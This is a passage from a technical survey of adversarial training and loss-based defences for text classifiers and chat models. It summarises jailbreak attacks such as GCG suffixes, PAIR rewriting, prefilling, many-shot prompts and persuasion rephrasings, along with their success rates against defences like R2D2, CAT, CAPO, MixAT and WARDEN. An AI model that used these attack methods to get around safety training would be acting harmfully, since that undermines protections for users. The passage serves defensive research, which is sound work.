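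A failed attack is also weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. Athalye and colleagues supported their verdict on PGD training partly by noting that Mądry and colleagues had checked for the usual signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't identify every case, so checking for them isn't a conclusive test. They studied image defences that add random noise, so their finding limits what the checklist can establish without showing that PGD training fails.

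### Few steps and stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps on the small photographs and 40 on a simpler set of handwritten digits. FreeLB's reported settings include three steps (K = 3). Citing Qin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues warn that PGD training with few steps can leave a highly convoluted loss surface that stronger attacks easily break. They give this as a reason to prefer FreeLB to PGD training, but FreeLB also takes few steps.

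They tested for the problem by running 2,000 PGD steps around sentences that every model had classified correctly. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise in loss was 0.0006 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.0128 after PGD training, so PGD training did worse than no defence. The PGD-trained model also had a higher loss on the clean sentences, so it may just have been less confident. On the other two tasks, PGD training reduced the rise. FreeLB had the smallest rise on all three, at about 0.0001 on CoLA.

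Zhu and colleagues also found that the search reached almost the same loss from 100 random starting points, for models trained with and without FreeLB. This makes it less likely that FreeLB's good result came from a search that got stuck. However, the test covers only a small region around each sentence, with a radius chosen so that a reference model made no mistakes under PGD. The median rises in loss were far too small to change a label. FreeLB made the model's output smoother close to each sentence, but the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a larger change, such as a replaced word.

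### Training on actual text

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-based attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit can produce. It can, but it also has to stay inside the ball, so it misses some changes that an edit can make. In the one-word example, the ball around "good" left out "decent", the most damaging replacement. Someone editing text can also insert a word, which adds an embedding to the sequence. FreeLB can't represent that change because it moves only the embeddings already there.

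Discrete adversarial training avoids this mismatch by adding altered texts to the training data. Goyal and colleagues distinguish it from methods that perturb values inside the network as a form of regularisation. By 2021, most studies of discrete training had tested it only against the attack used to produce the training examples. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, considered improvement against that attack unsurprising and also tested their own method, A2T, against other attacks.

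A2T's attack resembles TextFooler but needs less computation. It ranks the words in a text by the size of the gradient at each embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass instead of a separate pass for every word. It also looks up synonyms in a precomputed list and uses a smaller model to check that the meaning is preserved.

Text attacks are too slow to repeat at every training step. Finding a continuous perturbation takes only a few passes through the model being trained, but a text attack has to search through combinations of words, and some searches take tens of thousands of forward passes to produce one example. Most text attacks also need a second network to check that the meaning hasn't changed, and the one TextFooler uses can take up 9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Yoo and Qi concluded that the attack and the training could not run on the same GPU. Their own method attacked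 1,000 film reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Even with their method, attacking all 20,000 reviews in their training set once would take about 33 hours.

A2T therefore produces its texts in bulk. After one ordinary pass through the training data, it attacks the current model until it has enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. It trains on these together with the originals, weighting both losses equally, and then produces a new batch for the next pass. There are three such passes. Raising the share above 20% did not make the model more robust in the paper's test on film reviews.

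With this shortcut, the examples go out of date. Danskin's theorem concerns the worst perturbation for the current parameters, but A2T may train on a text generated thousands of updates earlier. FreeAT had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

The results depended heavily on the attack and the dataset. On film reviews, A2T cut the success rate of its own attack on BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%. But on short review snippets, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on restaurant and business reviews it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. Yoo and Qi tested two versions of their method on two models and four datasets, using four attacks from other researchers. Training lowered the success rate in 59 of the 64 comparisons, though often by only a few percent. Some of the benefit did not require adversarial search. When they instead expanded the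 training data with film reviews translated into German and back, the success rate of A2T's attack fell to 33.1%.

The arguments for adversarial training apply to different versions of it. FreeLB and TAVAT need no synonyms, but they train on embedding perturbations that don't correspond to actual text. A2T trains on the kind of text an attacker would send, but it needs a source of synonyms, and it also faces Wang and Lin's objection that a defender can't know the attacker's synonym list.

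Word swaps remain the standard test for classifiers. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a certified defence, still measures robustness with three word-substitution attacks and takes its synonyms from the eight nearest neighbours of each word. Researchers are also still asking how far training against one attack protects against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training usually targets specific attacks. It studies whether, for example, training against word swaps also protects against inserted passages in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results.

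## The case for adversarial training in generative language models

A harmful request to a chatbot has many acceptable replies and many harmful ones, so there is no single correct label for the model to keep under attack. Supporters of adversarial training therefore pair each harmful request with two sample answers, one the model should avoid and one it should prefer. They also argue that ordinary safety training is too shallow. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a model's harmful abilities without removing them, which would explain why new attack prompts keep bringing them back.

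### A loss without a correct label

The loss that most of these methods share comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a paper that also introduced a widely used set of harmful test requests. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. A second dataset contains harmless prompts u with ordinary answers v. The inner loop searches the perturbation set for the version of the request, x̂, that makes h most probable. In the form used by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, the training step then reduces

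L = log p(h | x̂) − log p(r | x̂) − log p(v | u),

averaged over the data. The "away" term, log p(h | x̂), falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable under attack. The "toward" term, −log p(r | x̂), falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The retention term, −log p(v | u), holds ordinary behaviour in place on harmless prompts that nobody has attacked.

Suppose that under attack the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.1. The away and toward terms are −0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, the sum falls to −1.61. A model that refused every prompt would lower the sum further, but it would give ordinary answers almost no probability, and the retention term would become very large.

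Researchers disagree about whether the away term should have a lower bound. Mazeika and colleagues used −log(1 − p(h | x̂)), which is nearly zero once the harmful answer is improbable. When that probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, their term drops by only 0.01, whereas log p(h | x̂) drops by 4.6 and has no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the unbounded version tended to dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests, so they nearly switched it off below a cut-off, usually −5. They also tried the bounded version but couldn't produce a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used the bounded version and didn't report this problem.

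The retention term also has two common forms. One trains the model on ordinary answers, as above. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' output probabilities on the same harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the second. They suggest it helps when the sample answers are worse than what the model would have written itself, since the model doesn't have to imitate them.

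This loss also weakens one of the theoretical arguments for adversarial training. Danskin's theorem requires the inner loop to raise exactly the quantity that the training step lowers, but here the search only looks for a perturbation that makes h probable. A different perturbation might make the refusal less probable, so the theorem applies to the away term but not the toward term. Xhonneux and colleagues mention computing a separate attack for each term but leave this for future work, noting that it would take more computation.

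### R2D2 and attacks written in tokens

Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, which they had found to be the most effective attack on robust models. GCG appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and improves the suffix over many rounds. Producing one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU, far too slow to repeat for every example at every training step.

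Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), spreads the search across training. It keeps a pool of 180 requests, each with an adversarial suffix. At each step it draws eight of them at random, runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current model and trains on the results. The improved suffixes stay in the pool so that later searches can start from them, much as TAVAT starts from the perturbation it last stored for a token. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Because it updates each suffix against the current model just before training on it, R2D2 largely avoids the out-of-date examples that A2T trains on.

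Earlier attempts at adversarial training for language models had given negative results. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the open model Mistral 7B for 500 steps. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which was among the most robust open models at the time. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while Mistral's chat version scored 6.5.

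R2D2 also made PAIR and TAP less successful, but by a smaller margin than GCG. In these attacks, which look nothing like GCG, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. Averaged over all attacks, the R2D2 model was still less robust than Llama 2 7B Chat. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may have to include several kinds of attack, as Yoo and Qi's results on classifiers had suggested.

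### CAT and CAPO

Even with a persistent pool, GCG needs 2,565 forward passes to update one example for five rounds, because each round tests 512 candidate suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues dropped the suffix and perturbed the embeddings of the request, which takes ten forward and ten backward passes. They let each token's embedding move by up to ε, which they set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. For the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of that average.

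The basic method is called CAT, for continuous adversarial training. It uses the loss above, with "Sorry, I can't do that" as the refusal for every harmful request. The training data has about seven harmless examples for each harmful one.

A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the model with p₀, the original model before training, through the quantity

m = log[ p(r | x̂) / p(h | x̂) ] − log[ p₀(r | x) / p₀(h | x) ],

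and minimises (m − 1/(2β))². The first logarithm is the log-odds of refusing under attack, and the second is the original model's log-odds of refusing the plain request. With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2, which means that the odds of refusal under attack should be about 7.4 times the original odds. If the original model favoured refusal by 3 to 1, training aims for about 22 to 1. Overshooting the target increases the loss, so CAPO has a built-in limit that the unbounded away term lacks. Xhonneux and colleagues apply the perturbation only to the model in training, because training was unstable when they also perturbed the original model's input.

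They tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Before training | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GCG | 70 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2B | PAIR | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GCG | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | PAIR | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 87.5 | 17.5 | not tested |
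| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 90 | 77.5 | not tested |

The GCG results are the strongest part of the case for CAT. GCG suffixes mostly stopped working on the trained models, even though the training included no suffixes. CAT made no difference to PAIR attacks on Phi-3-mini and little difference on Mistral 7B, while CAPO stopped them completely on Phi-3-mini. The CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini still gave harmful answers to 17.5% of the requests when the attacker filled the prompt with 64 examples of a chatbot complying.

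To check whether the perturbations were responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO training without them. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request each. With perturbations from a single attack step instead of ten, the success rate fell by 62.5 points on Gemma, at least as large a drop as with ten steps. The small radius probably helps, as it did when Mądry and colleagues trained on images with one step. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version only against GCG.

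### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues moved the perturbation deeper into the network with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the residual stream partway through the model. The residual stream consists of a vector for each token, which each layer reads and adds its own result to. They expect these vectors to represent more abstract features than the input embeddings do, and hypothesise that this makes it easier to remove the parts of the network responsible for unwanted behaviour.

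In Llama 2 7B they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each within its own radius. They changed only the positions that belong to the prompt, because the attack and the training step use different answers. Their attack minimises

−log p(h | x̂) − log(1 − p(r | x̂)),

where x̂ now stands for the prompt with its hidden states perturbed. This is the defence's own loss on harmful requests with the two answers exchanged, so the search also tries to make the refusal improbable, which the attack in CAT does not. Earlier work on latent adversarial training had used untargeted attacks, which only push the model away from the desired answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds, the untargeted version was about as good against some attacks and much worse against others.

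Their best models combined hidden-state perturbations with the embedding perturbations of Xhonneux and colleagues. The next table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent. Refusal training here means training with the away, toward and retention terms but no perturbation. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Many-shot prompts contain a long series of examples in which a chatbot complies.

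| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest rate on every attack, but its own contribution is only the difference between the last two columns. Against GCG, refusal training accounts for 15.8 of the 18.8 points gained. Xhonneux and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from training without attacks. The two groups used different models, data and losses, so the benefit of the perturbations seems to depend a lot on what ordinary refusal training has already achieved. That benefit is clearest against PAIR, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to it.

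The Llama 3 comparison also has no model trained on embedding perturbations alone, so it can't show what perturbing the hidden states added. Sheshadri and colleagues did include such a model for Llama 2 7B, and the combined method was more robust on average. They warn that their automatic judge overstates attack success, and that in some cases most of the replies it marked as harmful may not have been harmful. They still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the Llama 3 model.

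### MixAT

R2D2 had trouble with rewritten requests, and CAT protected some models from them but not others. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine text and embeddings in one perturbation set. They rephrase the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then run the embedding attack from the rephrased version. If R(x) is the set of rephrasings and B(ε) a ball of radius ε around zero, the perturbation set is

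R(x) + B(ε),

which contains every point within ε of some rephrasing. By default, half the training batches use this set and the other half perturb the plain request.

The one-word classifier from earlier shows why this differs from training on the two attacks separately. With a radius of 0.5, no perturbation of "good" changes the label, because the boundary is about 0.67 away. Replacing "good" with "decent" doesn't change it either, since its score of 0.5 is still positive. But "decent" is only 0.22 from the boundary, so an embedding attack that starts from "decent" can push the score down to about −0.62 and flip the label.

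Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it. By that measure, attacks broke all 40 test requests on Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. MixAT reduced this to 15% according to the paper's main results table, though its text gives 12.5%. Training on rephrasings without embedding perturbations left 77.5% broken. Training on rephrasings in some batches and embedding perturbations in others, without ever applying both to the same request, left 22.5%. MixAT beat that last version by only three requests, but it also generally did better when the researchers varied the share of rephrased requests.

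They also tested whether the attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training. When they instead generated every attack in advance on the original model and trained on that fixed set, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded was higher, at 25% rather than 12.5% on Zephyr 7B and 52.5% rather than 25% on Llama 3 8B. This is good evidence that updating the attacks in the inner loop gives protection that a fixed set of attack prompts can't.

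MixAT remained weakest against GCG. When Dékány and colleagues added GCG suffixes to 10% of the training mix, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded fell to 7.5% on Zephyr 7B, but training took several times as long.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the starting points matter more than earlier methods assumed. Models that resist optimised suffixes can still fail when somebody translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. They keep the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour and run CAT on them.

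On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours after this training. Without the embedding perturbations the figure was 88%, mainly because the model was then vulnerable to an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. The figure was also 88% with ordinary CAT, because that model was vulnerable to prompts written by the diffusion model. That comparison favours the new method, since Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from the same kind of generator they used for the attack. CAT did about as well on the other attacks. The experiment does support using both parts together, because neither protected the model on its own.

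### WARDEN

All of these methods average the loss over the training examples, so the average can be low even if the model is badly vulnerable on a few requests, as long as it already refuses many others. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives high-loss examples more weight. WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

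WARDEN minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the examples can produce, provided that the weights stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence c of equal weights. For a batch with losses L₁ to Lₙ on the harmful requests, this works out as

λc + τ log[ (1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ) ], with τ = λ + κ.

Here κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and λ controls how much extra weight hard examples get. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). Suppose three examples have a loss of 0.5 and a fourth has a loss of 2.5. Plain averaging gives the fourth a weight of 25%, compared with about 29% at τ = 10 and about 71% at τ = 1. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model's parameters or solves for the best value at every training step.

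On Llama 2 7B, adding WARDEN to CAT reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 10.63% to 6.50%. The rate was 11.25% with no defence, so CAT alone barely lowered it. Most of the improvement from WARDEN was against GCG, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 20%, a difference of five requests in a test set of 40.

The effect was larger where the original method had performed worse. On Mistral 7B, WARDEN cut the average for CAPO from 44.12% to 20.63%, with little change in the model's usefulness. On Zephyr 7B it cut the average from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the model went from answering 97.5% of simple harmless requests to 47.5%, so at least part of that gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

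The strength of the reweighting has to be chosen carefully. With λ fixed at 5, CAPO on Mistral 7B had an average attack success rate of 53.6%, higher than without reweighting. Letting the weights move too far from equal also made the model less robust, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overemphasis on a few examples. They also acknowledge that giving hard training examples more weight doesn't guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

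Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, keep the weighting unchanged and add a penalty on the embedding matrix. The penalty is the variance of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions. It therefore discourages a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others. In tests on six models and six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT.

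Zhang et al. and Hu et al. still tested on open models from 2023 and 2024, and the models in the experiments described above have 2 to 32 billion parameters. None of these papers reports a commercial system trained by its developer with continuous adversarial training.

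## The case for changing the training objective instead

Adversarial training searches for damaging inputs so that the model can learn to withstand them. The search may be unnecessary if models fail under attack mainly because their output changes too sharply or because they are overconfident. Changing the loss could then correct the fault directly. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) conclude from experiments on classifiers that adversarial examples "are not a must" for better robustness. Wang and Lin prefer objective-based defences because these defences need no synonym list or particular architecture and add little to training time.

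### The worst case as a gradient penalty

The straight-line approximation that attackers use also connects the two approaches. If g is the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖, so

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(s + r) ≈ L(s) + ε‖g‖.

The right-hand side involves no search. A trainer can minimise it by adding the length of the gradient, weighted by ε, to the ordinary loss. This requires differentiating the gradient with respect to the parameters, a technique Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation.

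In the one-word classifier, the gradient at "good" has length 0.408. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.201 + 0.204 = 0.405, while the exact worst-case loss is 0.520. The penalty underestimates the increase by more than a third because the loss gets steeper as the score falls, and the penalty uses only the slope at the starting point. The error grows roughly with the square of ε, from about 0.004 at ε = 0.1 to about 0.52 at ε = 1.

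An inaccurate estimate can still be useful for training. One step on the penalised loss, with a learning rate of 1, moves w from (2, −1) to about (2.268, −0.785) and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.411. The adversarial training step reached 0.402 and the ordinary step 0.457, so in this example the penalty provides most of the benefit of adversarial training without a search. But a deep network's loss is much less regular, and its slope at a training text may be a poor guide to its value a short distance away.

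The penalty can also shrink without making the model harder to attack. Suppose training multiplies w by 10, giving (20, −10). The score for "good" rises to 15, the model becomes almost certain of its answer, and the gradient of the loss falls below 0.00001. The penalty is now practically zero, but the decision boundary hasn't moved. A perturbation of length 0.7 still flips the label and raises the loss to 1.07. PGD would still find this perturbation because it uses only the gradient's direction, not its length.

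### Penalising the sensitivity of every layer

Training can avoid the blind spot by penalising changes in the model's scores or internal representations instead of changes in its loss. The gradient of the one-word classifier's score is w itself, so multiplying w by 10 makes this penalty 10 times larger. For a layer with many outputs, the equivalent of this gradient is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates of change of every output with respect to every number in the input embeddings.

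Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, propose JACHESS, which penalises both the Jacobian and the Hessian. The Hessian contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Curvature is what the simple gradient penalty leaves out. In the one-word example, adding the second-order term for the loss raises the estimate from 0.405 to 0.499, much closer to the true 0.520. JACHESS applies the idea to the outputs of each layer k, and adds this penalty to the loss:

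Σ over k of λ_k ( ‖J_k‖ + Σ over d of ‖H_k,d‖ ).

Here J_k is the layer's Jacobian, H_k,d is the Hessian of its d-th output, λ_k sets the weight of the layer, and the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

These matrices are far too large to compute in full, so Jukić and Šnajder estimate their size from random projections. They draw a random vector v, combine the layer's outputs z into the single number v · z, and compute its gradient with one backward pass. The squared length of that gradient, averaged over many draws, equals the squared size of the Jacobian. For example, a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) has squared size 14. If the entries of v are random signs, v = (1, 1) gives the gradient (2, 2), with squared length 8, and v = (1, −1) gives (2, −4), with squared length 20, for an average of 14. For the Hessians, which take more computation, JACHESS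 picks 10 outputs per layer at random for each batch.

Jukić and Šnajder found that preserving the pre-trained model's pattern of smoothness worked best, so they gave larger weights λ_k to layers that were already smooth. The penalty doesn't use labels, so they could also apply it to unlabelled text in an extra phase. With this phase, the average score on a standard set of language tasks rose from 75.2% to 78.3% for BERT and from 86.8% to 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The models' probabilities also became more accurate.

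To test robustness, Jukić and Šnajder added random noise to the embeddings and, separately, corrupted up to 20% of the tokens. At 20% corruption, JACHESS raised BERT's average score from 67.1% to 72.9% and Llama 2's from 78.6% to 82.9%. A rival penalty that acted only on the final scores gave no significant protection against noise in the embeddings, which suggests that smoothing the intermediate layers matters. But too much smoothing does harm. Penalising the curvature of 50 outputs per layer instead of 10 lowered BERT's score on clean text to 75.4%.

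None of these tests used an attack, and tolerating random noise is poor evidence that a model can resist perturbations chosen by an attacker. JACHESS makes models smoother and more accurate, but whether it protects them against TextFooler or PGD is still unknown.

### Limiting confidence

The ordinary classification loss always rewards more confidence. Doubling w in the one-word classifier cuts the loss on "good" from 0.201 to 0.049, although it doesn't change the label of any word. Label smoothing removes this incentive by asking for less than full certainty. With C possible labels and a smoothing strength α, the target probabilities are

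1 − α + α/C for the correct label, and α/C for each of the others.

The loss is −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the target for label k and p_k is the model's probability for that label. With two labels and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these targets, which happens at a score of about 2.2 in the one-word classifier. Raising the score further increases the loss.

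The adversarial variant applies the worst-case idea to the label instead of the text. In its simplest form, it moves all of α to the label with the lowest current predicted probability, since that increases the loss most. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with the first label correct. Spreading α evenly adds about 0.24 to the loss, on top of the term for the correct label, while giving it all to the third label adds about 0.46. The trainer can read the worst label from the model's output, so this maximisation requires almost no extra computation.

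Wang and Lin cite 2023 experiments by Yang and colleagues in which smoothing made text classifiers more resistant to both white-box and black-box attacks. It is less clear why this works. In the one-word classifier, smoothing limits the size of w, but the size of w has no effect on which words flip the label. If smoothing makes a deep network more robust, it must also change what the network learns. Perhaps a network that isn't rewarded for extreme confidence relies less on a few strongly predictive words.

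Flooding limits the training loss instead of the target probabilities. Ishida and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to reduce overfitting. It replaces the average loss J on a batch with

|J − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. Nothing changes while J is above b. Once J drops below b, the gradient reverses and training pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.1, a batch loss of 0.04 counts as 0.16.

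Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why this might improve robustness. Near the flood level, training alternates between steps that lower the loss and steps that raise it. Let η be the learning rate, θ the parameters and h(θ) the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. After one step down and one step up, the parameters are approximately

θ − (η²/2) ∇‖h(θ)‖².

The two steps nearly cancel, leaving a small step that shortens h. Training therefore drifts towards a region where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. The calculation assumes that both steps use the same loss function, although in practice each uses a different batch.

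Flooding shortens the gradient with respect to the parameters, whereas the gradient penalty shortens the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which is the one an attacker uses. In the one-word classifier, the embedding gradient has length 0.408 and the parameter gradient 0.204. Both are proportional to the probability of the wrong label, but the embedding gradient also depends on the size of w and the parameter gradient on the size of the embedding, so shortening one needn't shorten the other. To connect flooding to robustness, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that links flat parameter regions to robustness. They also show that their model's loss changes less than other models' when they add random noise to the embeddings, which is the same weak kind of test that Jukić and Šnajder used.

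The choice of b makes a big difference, and a good value for one dataset may not suit another. Liu and colleagues' version, Flooding-X, sets b to the training loss at the point where the model is about to overfit. It finds this point by comparing gradients across batches. If the gradients point in similar directions on average, an update that helps one batch also helps the others. When they begin to oppose each other, the model has started to memorise individual batches.

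With this method, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 10.8% to 34.9%. Ordinary flooding reached only 26.4%, even though Liu and colleagues tried values of b in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. Either b needs to be tuned in smaller steps, or results vary considerably between training runs.

Wang and Lin later found little benefit from Flooding-X. They argue that holding the loss above a threshold stops the model from learning the finer details of the decision boundary. The length of training may also have contributed, since flooding does nothing until the loss falls below the threshold. Wang and Lin trained for four passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues trained for ten and saw accuracy under attack rise steeply from the seventh.

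### Training at a high temperature

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, change the step that converts logits into probabilities. During training they divide every logit l by a temperature T, so that the probability of label c is

exp(l_c/T) / Σ over i of exp(l_i/T).

Raina and colleagues return to T = 1 at test time. During training, the high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so the model learns logits that are further apart to compensate. With two labels, 90% confidence requires a gap between the logits of about 2.2 at T = 1, 22 at T = 10 and 440 at T = 200, the temperature in their main experiments. They suggest that an attack then has to change the logits much more to flip the label.

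A wider gap between logits doesn't necessarily force an attacker to change the text more. Training the one-word classifier at T = 10 could produce the wider gap just by multiplying w by 10, and "good" would still be 0.67 from the boundary. Raina and colleagues also suggest that high temperatures flatten the loss surface, but leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

Another possible reason is that high temperatures let easy examples influence training for longer. In ordinary training, where T = 1, an example with a score of 5 has less than 1% of the influence of a badly misclassified one. At T = 10 it has about 38%, so training would continue to move the boundary away from examples that the model already classifies correctly.

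High-temperature training widens the gap between logits, while label smoothing limits it. A model trained at T = 200 is therefore extremely confident when it runs at T = 1, so lower confidence at test time can't explain why both methods work. Extreme confidence can also make a model look robust by hiding useful signals from the attacker. Raina and colleagues recalibrated their models before attacking them, and part of the improvement in robustness remained.

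In their experiments, very high temperatures reduced accuracy, probably because the labels became too hard to learn from. Normalising the gradients during training helped preserve accuracy on clean text. The best temperature was similar for every attack they tried, so a developer could choose it using one attack and expect it to suit others.

Wang and Lin vary the temperature from one example to the next, using

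T = 10 + 0.5H,

where H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty. They report slightly better robustness than with a fixed T = 10 in most of their tests, and attribute this to treating easy and hard examples differently. With two labels, though, H is never more than 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. It isn't obvious why such a small adjustment would help.

### Recovering the input from the gradient

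Smoothing and flooding do not constrain the direction of the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, train language models so that this gradient carries information about the text. They start from the observation that robust image classifiers tend to have gradients that look meaningful to people. Some research also suggests that training a classifier to have meaningful gradients makes it more robust.

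The first experiment used a small text classifier that sorted product reviews by language and star rating. An extra term in the loss rewarded gradients that pointed from a review's internal representation towards that of another review in the same class. Accuracy under attack ranged from 25.7% to 49.3% across five attack settings, compared with 8.9% to 36.5% for the ordinary classifier. A second version, which made the gradient reproduce the input, did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier in all five settings.

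Inverse Language Modeling extends the second idea to generative models. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the model on a text and compute the ordinary loss for predicting each next token.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input embeddings, without updating the parameters yet.
3. Normalise the vector at each position and multiply it by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
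4. Treat these scores as a guess at the input token. Add the loss on this guess, multiplied by 2, to the ordinary loss, and update the parameters.

The method needs double backpropagation but no inner loop. Gabrielli and colleagues tested versions in which the model must recover every token, a hidden subset of tokens, or only a hidden first token. For each version, they tried using either the gradient itself in step 3 or the embedding minus the gradient, which is where a step that lowers the loss would end.

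They trained very small models, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used GCG to search for a nonsensical opening that made the rest of a story more probable than its real opening did. The models had no safety training, so this attack tests whether a model depends on sensible input, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

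The table shows GCG's success rate, a recovery score and perplexity. The recovery score measures how well a model can reconstruct a missing opening from the rest of the text, and 100% means the reconstructed and original openings contain the same set of tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Tokens to recover | Vector used | GCG success | Recovery score | Perplexity |
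|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | none | 95.9% | 19.7% | 4.83 |
| Every token | gradient | 88.1% | 0.7% | 5.07 |
| Every token | embedding minus gradient | 82.8% | 21.2% | 5.08 |
| Hidden subset | gradient | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.79 |
| Hidden subset | embedding minus gradient | 85.5% | 0.1% | 5.42 |
| Hidden first token | gradient | 85.0% | 10.7% | 8.41 |
| Hidden first token | embedding minus gradient | 89.3% | 12.6% | 6.82 |

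Every version was harder to attack than the ordinary model, but GCG still succeeded against five of the six more than 80% of the time. The version that was best at recovering text reduced GCG's success rate by 13.1 points with only a small increase in perplexity. When GCG succeeded against that version, the loss on the continuation was on average 1.46 lower with the nonsensical opening than with the real one, compared with 2.31 lower for the ordinary model.

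Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that this version is more robust because its output depends more closely on the actual prompt. The recovery scores barely support this explanation, since the ordinary model recovered nearly as much text. The training task may have been too easy to teach this version much about recovery. A token's embedding already identifies it, so the model can succeed at the task as long as subtracting the gradient doesn't change the embedding too much. If so, the extra loss may work mainly as another penalty on large gradients.

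The 0.8% result is hard to interpret. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the experiment from the start of training and got the same result, so a faulty run is unlikely, and they call for a deeper investigation. Better recovery of the input can't explain the result, because this version's recovery score was only 2.8%. Gradient masking might explain it. GCG shortlists tokens using the embedding gradients that this training alters, so it may shortlist poor tokens and miss openings that would still do damage. An attack that doesn't use gradients could help show whether masking is the cause, but Gabrielli and colleagues attacked their language models only with GCG.

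They also argue that adversarial training often needs a larger model or longer training to predict ordinary text equally well. Their experiments compare Inverse Language Modeling only with ordinary training, so they do not measure any advantage over adversarial training. They leave tests on models with a billion or more parameters, and tests of fine-tuning existing models, to future work.

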